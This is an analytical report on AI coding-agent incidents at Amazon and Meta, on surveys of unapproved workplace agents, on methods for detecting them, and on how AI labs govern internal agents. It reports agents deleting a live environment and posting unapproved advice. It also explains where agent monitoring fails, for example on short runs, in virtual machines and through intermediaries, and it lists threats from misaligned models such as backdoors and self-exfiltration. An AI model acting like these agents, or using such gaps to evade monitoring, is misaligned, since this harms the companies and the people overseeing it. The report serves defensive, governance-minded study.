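Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 for its own engineers and paying customers. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and the system was down for 13 hours. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported this in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, citing four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment."

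An environment is the set of servers, settings and data that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is a normal way to repair a test copy that nobody depends on. In production, the live system that customers use, the service stays down until the rebuild is finished. The newspaper also reported that the change went ahead without the usual approval from a second person.

Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February that GeekWire called unusually pointed. The company confirmed an interruption in one of its 39 regions to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the event affected only parts of mainland China.

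A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and users can configure what it may do. So someone either approved the destructive step or had already allowed Kiro to take it, and Amazon has not said which. A senior AWS employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, said that engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention," which suggests that Kiro was working without asking for authorisation.

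Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. That detail still comes only from the anonymous sources.

The employee also described at least two outages involving AI. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the company had said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service." Both replies could be accurate if the second incident occurred in a system that only employees use.

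### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, which Amazon attributed to a faulty code deployment. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* put that day's reported loss at 6.3 million orders.

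The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single mistake did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common features. In it, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told junior and mid-level engineers that a more senior engineer would have to sign off any AI-assisted change. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg, who cited the newspaper's comparison of two versions.

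Amazon then published another correction, saying that only one of the incidents reviewed had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki." Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders* reported that an internal review had named Q, another of Amazon's AI tools, as a primary contributor to the 2 March incident. If only one incident involved AI, the 2 March incident was probably the one with the outdated wiki. The review's finding is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that the cause had nothing to do with AI. However, no public evidence links AI to the much larger outage on 5 March,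 so AI can't be blamed for most of the lost orders.

The briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but Amazon's denial covers only a few outages within one week. The denial does not address whether AI-assisted changes contributed to the earlier incidents.

### Meta's Sev 1 incident

In March 2026, an agent's advice led Meta to expose internal data to its own staff. The reports give this sequence:

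1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. Another employee followed the advice, which was inaccurate.
5. Staff gained access to sensitive company and user data that they had no authorisation to see.

The Information reported the incident based on internal communications and an incident report. Meta confirmed to Axios that the agent had posted without approval, but Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* credited The Information for the account of the employee who followed the advice. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated summary, gives the duration as about two hours and the severity as "Sev 1", a rating Meta uses for serious incidents.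 It also calls the agent "Meta's OpenClaw", apparently confusing the in-house tool with the product it resembled.

Meta told The Information that "no user data was mishandled" and told Axios that there was no evidence that any employee had accessed the exposed data. The statement to Axios is more cautious, and its value as evidence depends on how completely Meta's logs record access to the data.

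### How an agent's action or advice causes harm

Kiro reportedly caused damage directly, using an engineer's permissions. In Amazon's retail business, a person made the damaging change after reading an agent's advice. Meta's incident combined the two, because the agent used its forum access without permission and an employee then used their own access to do what it suggested.

Most controls that companies apply to agents are designed for agents that take actions themselves, and they protect much less against an agent that gives bad advice to someone with wide access.

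| Control | When the agent acts | When a person follows the agent's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow role for the agent | Blocks any action outside the role | No effect on what the person can do |
| An approval prompt | Someone can refuse the action | Helps only if the agent needs approval to post its advice |
| A ban on deleting live systems | Blocks the deletion | Also works if the ban covers people |
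| A label showing the advice came from AI, with its source and date | Little effect | The reader can check the source |
| A second person's review | The reviewer may spot a destructive command | The reviewer may know that the advice is wrong |
| Gradual rollout and quick reversal | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Under least privilege, Kiro would not have had permission to delete the environment. At Meta, the same principle could have let the agent draft a forum post but not publish it. The engineer would then have seen the answer first, though they might have approved it anyway. A check on the change itself would have been more dependable, because widening access to user data is risky whatever the reason.

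Labeling an answer with its source and date takes little effort and might have helped Amazon's retail engineer. If the tool had shown that its answer came from an old wiki page, the engineer would have had a reason to doubt it, but would still have had to notice the date and look for something newer.

### "User error, not AI error"

According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon used this phrase for the Kiro outage and said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved." Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a command typed by hand.

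This argument has considerable merit. Kiro could not have made the change with a narrower role. Ordinary automation can also do far more damage. Amazon blamed a bug in automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. An earlier problem with Amazon Q also involved permissions. An attacker got a malicious prompt into its code editor extension, which AWS traced to an access token with the wrong scope, according to TechTarget.

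But overly broad permissions do damage only when someone or something uses them. The expected number of harmful deletions is roughly *n* × *d* × *m*, where *n* is the number of changes attempted, *d* is the share of them that would wrongly delete something, and *m* is the chance that the permissions allow such a deletion. Amazon's explanation covers only *m*, but an agent can also affect *n* and *d*.

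Suppose engineers attempt 10,000 changes a year, one in 10,000 would wrongly delete a live system, and permissions fail to stop one in ten of those deletions. The company should expect one such outage every ten years. If agents raise the number of changes to 100,000 a year and are as careful as the engineers, the company should expect one every year. Amazon's claim that the same error could happen by hand would still be true, but it wouldn't explain the increase. To show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers attempt destructive changes, and it has published no such figures.

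The word "user" is also vague. The engineer's role was broader "than expected," so the engineer may not have known what the role allowed, and someone else may have set it up. In the retail case, anyone who read the outdated wiki could have made the same mistake. But a wiki page often shows the date of its last edit, which an AI tool's answer may leave out. Amazon has not published the answer its engineer received.

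Both sides have reasons to favour their own account. Amazon sells Kiro and was pushing its staff to use it, with a goal of 80% using it weekly. Some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times doubted that policy. Corey Quinn, who has long written about AWS, wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that the company's rebuttals had crossed the line from "informing" to "coping."

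Staff cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to handle more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs. Amazon disputed that the cuts had caused more outages.

Amazon identified a control that failed, but "user error" does not fully explain the outage. In its account of the retail incident, the company conceded that "our systems allowed" a mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon also changed procedures for whole groups of engineers, which would make little sense if the problem had been one careless person.

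### Peer review and the disputed sign-off rule

After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access." The Stack noted that the company had not defined "peer" or said whether the rule covered access by an agent.

The value of a colleague's review also depends on whether it covers the access or the action. Suppose an engineer asks for an hour's access to repair Cost Explorer. A colleague agrees, and the engineer starts an agent, which then deletes the environment. The company has followed its rule, but nobody has reviewed the deletion. Reviewing each destructive command would catch it, but would interrupt engineers more often. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all.

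Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for the retail site, covering about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. Automated checks also applied. Treadwell called these measures "controlled friction."

The separate rule on senior sign-off is disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported it as a new requirement, based on the Financial Times article. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The public accounts don't resolve this difference. Treadwell may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, or the company may have made it part of the wider reset, which applied to critical changes whether or not AI was involved.

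A rule that covers only AI-assisted changes would be hard to enforce, because the company would have to know which changes those are. The engineer who followed the wiki advice used no AI-generated code and might not have thought to declare AI assistance. A rule based on the importance of the system avoids this problem.

Amazon also had review rules already, but they didn't always work. According to *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, some failures happened where a requirement for two people to authorise changes was missing or where someone had bypassed it. For the requirement to be a control and not just a policy, the deployment system has to block any change with only one approval.

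Even then, the second person can develop approval fatigue. In June, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) quoted Amazon's top security engineer as saying people "are not terribly consistent." Treadwell planned to supplement human review with "deterministic and agentic safeguards," meaning fixed rules and AI checks.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

The best evidence on how much human reviewers can handle comes from a different company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed business software firm, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer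 within a year.

The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
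| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate the growth in code that no person reviewed. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but they couldn't keep up with the volume.

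The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a small, correct change may need no comment. But it would satisfy a rule requiring a second person's approval, and the record doesn't show whether that person read the code.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-authored code. But Nick Durkin, chief technology officer of Harness, which sells software delivery tools, told Axios, without giving figures, that the teams using AI most aggressively were having more deployment failures and security incidents. The study's measures could miss such incidents, as well as defects that take longer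 to appear. Less review may have done no harm at this firm, or the harm may not have shown up yet.

The firm gave developers unlimited budgets for AI tools and had a public target, so other companies may see smaller changes. Code review also differs from approving a command in production. Requests for production access may be rare enough for people to examine properly, but that would change if agents began making them all day.

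Human review has declined less uniformly in public code repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The median gap in review rates between these and AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced much of it. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so some of the difference between their rate and the 80% figure predates the agents.

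Developers don't always check AI-generated code before a colleague sees it. TechTarget reported on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

A company that relies on peer review therefore has to limit what it sends to reviewers or give them more time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. For a company like Amazon, human review would probably be most useful for deletions in production, changes to who can see user data, and deployments that affect the whole shop.

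### Similar incidents since March

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. That left almost no time for a person to intervene, so preventing the loss would have required a block or an approval step set up beforehand. In October, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reported that an agent with access to a production server had erased a finished season and months of work. As in the Kiro outage, both agents had enough access to destroy something valuable.

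Amazon had a different problem in the summer. A failed coding project using Claude cost it $1.8 million, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). Narrow permissions wouldn't have prevented this, because an agent can waste money without exceeding its permissions. A spending limit and an alert to the project's owner would have been more useful.

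These reports don't show how often approved agents cause harm, because companies rarely publicise their accidents and reporters choose the most striking ones. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey which suggests that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. The figure counts organisations with at least one outage, so it doesn't show how often a code change causes one, and it covers code that AI wrote rather than actions that agents took.

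In late October, Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) wrote that outcomes matter more than which tools engineers use. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, Bishop (2026) described the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. An engineer who spends an hour checking an agent's plan should have less to fear if managers apply the new standard when they judge people's work.

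## Unapproved agents: how common they are and how companies find them

Amazon and Meta had supplied the agents in their incidents, so they knew the agents existed. When staff bring in an agent without permission, the company may not know there is anything to isolate or switch off. Nobody has published a reliable count of unapproved agents at work. Surveys suggest that unapproved use of AI is common, but most of them asked about AI tools in general, which for most people means chatbots.

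### Surveys of unapproved use

The largest survey, an academic study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues titled *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), covered 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers.

Software companies paid for the others. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling technical failures. Okta, which sells login and identity systems, compares executives with staff in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Lagonsin (2026) describes a survey for AvePoint, which sells data governance software, in *Organisations lose sight of employee AI use, report finds*.

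| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne, with part of the money from KPMG | Workers in 47 countries who use AI | How often have you used AI against policy? How often have you avoided revealing that you used it? | 44% had broken policy and 61% had hidden use |
| Janke | PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in four countries | Have you used AI tools at work that you believed policy did not permit? | 66% had |
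| Okta | Okta | 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives in seven countries | Workers: have you ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval? Executives: how confident are you that you can see which AI tools your organisation uses? | 52% of workers had; 90% of executives were confident |
| Lagonsin | AvePoint | 750 business leaders in the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Can you tell whether staff use unapproved agents? | 21.1% could not |

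Gillespie and colleagues counted everyone who gave any answer other than "never". On that count, 44% of respondents had broken policy, 13% only rarely and 31% more often. 61% had hidden their AI use, 19% only rarely and 42% at least sometimes.

It is unclear which group PagerDuty's 66% figure describes, because Janke gives it once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI.

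Okta's question was broad, because a tool can lack explicit approval without breaking any rule. All the workers in its sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% doesn't describe staff in general. Okta compares this figure with the 90% of executives and calls those executives overconfident, but the two figures are compatible, since an executive with good monitoring might see plenty of unapproved use. Okta also doesn't say whether it matched executives with staff from the same companies. Its policy figures are better evidence of a gap, with 65% of executives considering their company's AI policy very clear, compared with 43% of workers.

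These surveys provide little evidence about agents that read files and run commands. Gillespie and colleagues published their results before OpenClaw existed, and 73% of the employees who used AI for work used general tools such as ChatGPT. Okta found that 68% of workers used agents, but it gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent. The difference matters because someone who pastes a customer list into a chatbot leaks that list, while an agent with access to a mailbox can keep reading new messages and may also be able to send email.

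AvePoint asked about agents separately. In its survey, 21.1% of leaders (about 158) could not tell whether staff used unapproved agents. This figure does not measure how many staff used them. For generative AI tools, the share of leaders who could not tell rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the security vendor Zenity commissioned, comes closest to a count of unapproved agents. In it, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100. An organisation can report only the agents it has found or suspects, so the real numbers may be higher.

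All the commercial sponsors sell something that a worried reader might buy. Okta's first recommendation, for instance, is to assume that staff use unapproved AI and to look for it with tools such as Okta's own. Sponsors therefore have a reason to choose broad definitions and publicise the most alarming results. In AvePoint's survey, 88.4% of organisations reported at least one breach involving AI agents in the past year. That high a rate suggests that respondents counted very minor events as breaches. The university had less incentive to exaggerate, and its study also found widespread rule-breaking, so the general finding is probably sound. How much of the rule-breaking involves agents is unknown.

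The university's full report, published with KPMG (2025), also compares employees by company policy. Among AI users at organisations that had banned generative AI, 67% reported breaches such as uploading sensitive data to public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. KPMG and the university conclude that bans may be ineffective. But these percentages cover only employees who use AI, so the 67% excludes anyone who obeyed a ban by not using it. Organisations with a lot of sensitive data may also be more likely to ban AI.

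### The traces an agent leaves on a laptop

A company can look for agents instead of asking about them, most simply by searching for their names. Microsoft's February guidance includes a query that searches 30 days of records from company machines for programs or commands containing "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot". It returns the machine and the user account, and the security team then checks whether the machine belongs to an approved trial. Another query lists the skills people have installed from ClawHub, starting with those on the fewest machines. By November, Microsoft's security software could also find certain agents automatically, including OpenClaw and Claude Desktop.

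A search by name will miss agents that employees write themselves, so in their November paper Canale and Soulis sorted the traces an agent can leave on a Windows laptop into six kinds. They compared Claude Code with a short Python script that imitated a home-made agent.

| Kind of trace | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the program | A file in a recognisable location | Only Python, which runs any Python script |
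| Activity while running | Starts command shells, the programs that carry out typed commands | Starts a command shell |
| Network connection | To Anthropic's servers | To Anthropic's servers |
| Installation | An editor extension, a software package and a launcher | None |
| Settings | Its own folders | None |
| History | A dated folder of past projects | None |

The home-made agent left only two useful traces, and both disappear when it stops. A software inventory, which lists installed products, would show that the laptop has Python, but that isn't suspicious on a developer's laptop.

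### Ordinary programs that behave like agents

Since a home-made agent has no recognisable name, a company might try to detect it by its behaviour. An agent typically keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands on the computer, but so do many ordinary programs. For example, the command "npm install" downloads packages of JavaScript code and runs their setup scripts.

Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that does everything an agent does but contacts a service other than an AI model. For example, if an agent script contacts a model every five seconds and sends a command to a shell each time, its twin might do the same but contact a public index of Python packages instead.

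A running program can be described by its behaviour and its identities. Behaviour includes the programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identities are the names of the software and of the services it contacts. If an agent and a harmless program behave the same way, a detector that uses only behaviour has to give both the same result. It will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the harmless program.

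This is certain for exact twins, but real agents and automation may differ in ways a better detector could use. For instance, a model's answer arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the answer ends. Canale and Soulis tested only simple behavioural rules and left richer ones to later research.

### How Agent Detector works

Their own program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity. It is open source, and a company can set it to scan every managed Windows laptop once an hour:

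1. The program reads Windows' own lists of running programs and open network connections. It sends nothing over the network.
2. It compares the connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. To match an address with a name, it uses the DNS cache, a short-lived record of the names that the computer has recently looked up. Anthropic also publishes address ranges that only its API uses, and the program can recognise those without the cache.
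3. If a program is connected to a model, Agent Detector checks whether it has also started a shell or another program that can act on the computer.
4. It adds any evidence from installed software, settings and history, and produces one finding for each tool and user.

The program ignores connections from web browsers, because someone using ChatGPT in a browser would otherwise trigger it constantly. The company has to find that kind of use through its web filters.

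### What the test found

Canale and Soulis tested the program on one workstation. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that ran harmless commands and contacted real services with an invalid key, so no model answered. They added three AI components that were not agents, such as a script that called a model but had no tools. They also included nine harmless workloads: three programs that behaved like agents, five ordinary developer tasks and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting.

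They ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and compared Agent Detector with two behavioural rules and a search for known program names. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector caught it in at least three of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| A script-running program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
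| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". The name search found none of the test agents because they were all home-made, but it did recognise commercial tools on the same workstation. Agent Detector also found all three AI components. In five further runs with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

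These results overstate how well Agent Detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. The researchers had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same workloads. Agent Detector raised no false alarms on the harmless workloads, but there were only nine of them. By the same calculation as for Yue's clean runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence.

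Timing is a bigger problem, because the test scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when the evidence was freshest, and an hourly scan will usually come later. Many AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector could recognise connections to them only until the DNS cache expired, which took five minutes at most. It also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, and one inside a virtual machine on the laptop.

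In a separate experiment, Agent Detector scanned for an agent that kept opening and closing its connection, and found it in 15 of 40 scans, or 37.5%. If such an agent runs for eight hours and is scanned for every hour, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.625⁸, or about 98%, assuming the scans are independent. If it runs for only five minutes a day, an hourly scan will coincide with it about one day in twelve, so the daily chance of finding it is about 3%. An hourly scan is therefore much more likely to find an assistant that runs all day than a short script, though a short script can also do damage, such as deleting a database.

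### How unapproved tools could multiply

Agents can also create software that nobody has approved. An employee's agent may leave behind a script, a scheduled task or even another agent. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved tools could therefore grow much faster than they did when people had to find or build each one themselves. In their model, the number of unapproved tools next month is

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

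where

- Xₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*;
- Aₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent;
- ρ is the number of new tools that each of these employees' agents creates in a month;
- φ is the share of the tools that can themselves create tools;
- σ is the number of new tools that each of those creates in a month, without a person's involvement;
- δ is the share of tools that the company retires, or staff abandon, each month.

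In a purely illustrative example, a company has 1,000 unapproved tools and 100 employees who use unapproved agents. Each employee's agent creates half a tool a month on average, which adds 50. A fifth of the existing tools, or 200, can create others at the same rate, which adds another 100. If 5% of the original tools disappear during the month, the company loses 50 and ends with 1,100. If 15% disappear, it loses 150 and stays at 1,000.

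The outcome depends on whether σφ, here 0.5 × 0.2 or 10% a month, is larger than δ, the share of tools retired each month. A company that started with no such tools and retired 5% a month would have about 800 after one year and 17,700 after five. If it retired 15% a month, it would have about 460 after one year and 950 after five, and never more than 1,000.

The model gives the conditions under which tools would multiply, but it isn't evidence that they are multiplying anywhere. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and if tools rarely create other tools without a person's help, the explosive case never occurs. The equation also leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks.

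The researchers treat detection as the first step towards raising δ, because a company can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found. Their detector would help with only some of the tools, since an ordinary script that an agent wrote and left behind doesn't contact a model and so looks like any other script. Companies can also reduce the other quantities by offering approved alternatives, which would lower the number of people using unapproved agents, and by applying least privilege, which would limit what those agents can create.

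### Personal agents that run in the cloud

Scanning a laptop will not find an agent that runs on its vendor's computers. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) describes people who began using Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots or xAI's Grok Bot for family calendars and shopping, and then talked about using similar agents with their work accounts.

Lorica cites monitoring data from the firm Jazz Security, in which Muse touched company data at 6% of companies on launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks. These figures are more relevant than the surveys because they cover agents specifically and are based on observed activity. But a company counts even if only one employee used the agent, so 39% of companies could mean a very small share of staff. Jazz Security is also a vendor, and Lorica doesn't say how many companies the data covers.

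An unapproved agent usually gets access through a grant, a standing permission that lets an outside app use an account without the password. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, points out that an employee gives this permission by clicking "Allow", and that most Microsoft 365 setups don't block this.

Connecting an agent to a work system can have effects that surprise even the person who connected it. Heaton describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report on his personal bank accounts in a private chat called "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted its first report, including his balance and biggest expenses, in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". It could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections.

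Company data can also leak through shared AI chats. In October, Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reported that researchers had found thousands of these chats in public internet records, some with data on employees' absences.

Grants are also the easiest way to find these agents, because the company's mail or file service keeps a list of them. Microsoft's guidance includes a query for apps with powerful permissions. A review based on it might go like this:

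1. An administrator lists the outside apps that can use company accounts, with each app's publisher, its permissions and the number of people who have allowed it in.
2. The administrator starts with the apps that hold the most powerful permissions, such as reading all of someone's mail or sending messages as them.
3. For each one, the security team confirms who the publisher is, asks the employee what the app does and decides whether the company needs it.
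4. The team withdraws the grants it doesn't accept. This cuts off the agent's access wherever the agent runs.
5. The company changes its settings so that an administrator has to approve powerful permissions in future.

The review has to be regular, because an app can ask for more permissions later. Microsoft's query shows which apps hold powerful permissions now, and the guidance also recommends alerts for changes.

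Some agents never appear on the list, such as those that sign in through a browser with a saved password. Their logins look like the employee's to the application, according to an October article in The Hacker News. xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) describes bots that each have their own cloud computer and use websites as the employee does. According to xAI, a bot has no identity or credentials of its own and acts as the signed-in employee.

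The company's logs will then attribute the agent's work to the employee. In March, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reported that most organisations could not clearly tell the two apart. A sign-in from an unfamiliar machine may still reveal the agent. xAI compares signing in on a bot's computer to setting up a new laptop, so a company that lets people sign in only from its own devices could block the session.

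An agent can arrive inside an app that the company has already approved, as with Chrome and the Claude app. Dots launched within ChatGPT, which Lorica says 85% of companies had approved. In mid-November, OpenAI turned Dots on by default for Enterprise customers. An administrator who sees ChatGPT on the list of grants may not realise that it now includes an agent. In *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Columbus (2026) found that security teams similarly had no central view of what Muse could access.

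No single method covers every kind of agent, so a company that relies on one of them will get a low count.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for program names | Known agents on company machines | Home-made, renamed and cloud agents |
| Network logs | Connections to AI services | The program behind the connection, models that run on the laptop, and often laptops used outside the office |
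| Laptop scan | Known agents, and home-made ones while they are connected to a recognised service | Short runs and cloud agents |
| Review of grants | Outside apps with access to company accounts | Agents that use a saved password, and new features of approved apps |
| Sign-in records | Sessions from unfamiliar machines | Agents in the employee's usual browser |

### Informing the user or blocking the agent

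When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the user's AI tools, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's policy. The window has no close button, and users have to tick a box to confirm they have read the policy. The window reappears after every scan for as long as the agent is there, but Agent Detector doesn't block anything.

Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this design. The first is the usual objection that bans lead people to switch to personal devices. The second is that most users mean well and may not know a policy exists. The third is that companies already have software that can block a program or website. Microsoft's discovery tool, by contrast, scans without telling users, so the company gets a list but employees learn nothing from the scan.

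The surveys only partly support the idea that people need information. Among workers in Okta's survey who had used unapproved tools, only 6% said they didn't know they needed approval. Far more said that their own accounts were easier to use (80%) or that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). The 66% in PagerDuty's survey believed that policy did not permit what they were doing. A notice would tell these people little they didn't already know, except that the company was aware of their use. However, KPMG's report says that 56% of employees who used AI had at some point done so without knowing whether it was allowed.

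Canale and Soulis tested whether their program finds agents, but not whether the notice changes what people do. A notice that returns every hour would appear about 40 times in a working week, and people may come to dismiss it as automatically as they approve an agent's commands. The record of the user's consent is also weak evidence, because any program running under the user's account can write it, including, in principle, the agent that the notice is about.

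A notice is also too slow if the agent is already causing harm, has access to customer records, or has a serious flaw that has just become public. In those cases, the company should withdraw the agent's access first and explain afterwards. For an employee trying out a coding assistant on harmless files, a conversation about approved alternatives may be enough. Janke reports that 39% of PagerDuty's respondents would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that they can't. They are unlikely to come forward if the first response is always a block or a warning on their record.

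### Staff privacy

Searching for agents means monitoring employees, though Agent Detector never records prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It records that a key for an AI service exists but doesn't store the key. Even if it lists only tool names, an hourly record of active agents gradually shows when each person works with one. Canale and Soulis therefore treat how long to keep the records and who may search them as design decisions.

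The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the company to have a legal basis for this monitoring. Canale and Soulis suggest the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems. They reject consent because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so the box in the notice confirms only that the user has received information. The company must also tell staff what it collects, and Canale and Soulis advise it to assume it needs a formal assessment of the risks to staff. French law requires employers to tell staff about such a tool in advance and, if they have at least 50 employees, to consult the works council.

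Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent trial on a small group, in which no notice window appears, so that the company can correct false alarms before they interrupt anyone. The company still has to inform and consult staff before the trial.

Personal agents make privacy harder to protect, because the same assistant may handle an employee's work mail and their family's calendar. A company can review access grants to see which of its accounts the agent can use and what the agent may do there. The company can then decide whether to withdraw that access without seeing what the agent does for the employee at home.

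## How OpenAI and Anthropic govern their own staff's agents

OpenAI and Anthropic make both the agents and the models behind them, and their own staff use new models first. Each new model makes a familiar agent partly experimental again, because well-tested software may be running a model that is only weeks old. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

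In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz describes "Model 2", which Anthropic reserves for internal use and considers somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. Because outside customers don't use Model 2, Anthropic has to find its faults itself.

Agents at these firms also work close to research code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model (one that behaves in ways its developers would clearly object to) could contribute to a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, these include undermining safety research, planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company. An agent that damages training code could affect every later model and everyone who uses it, whereas damage to a mailbox harms only one user.

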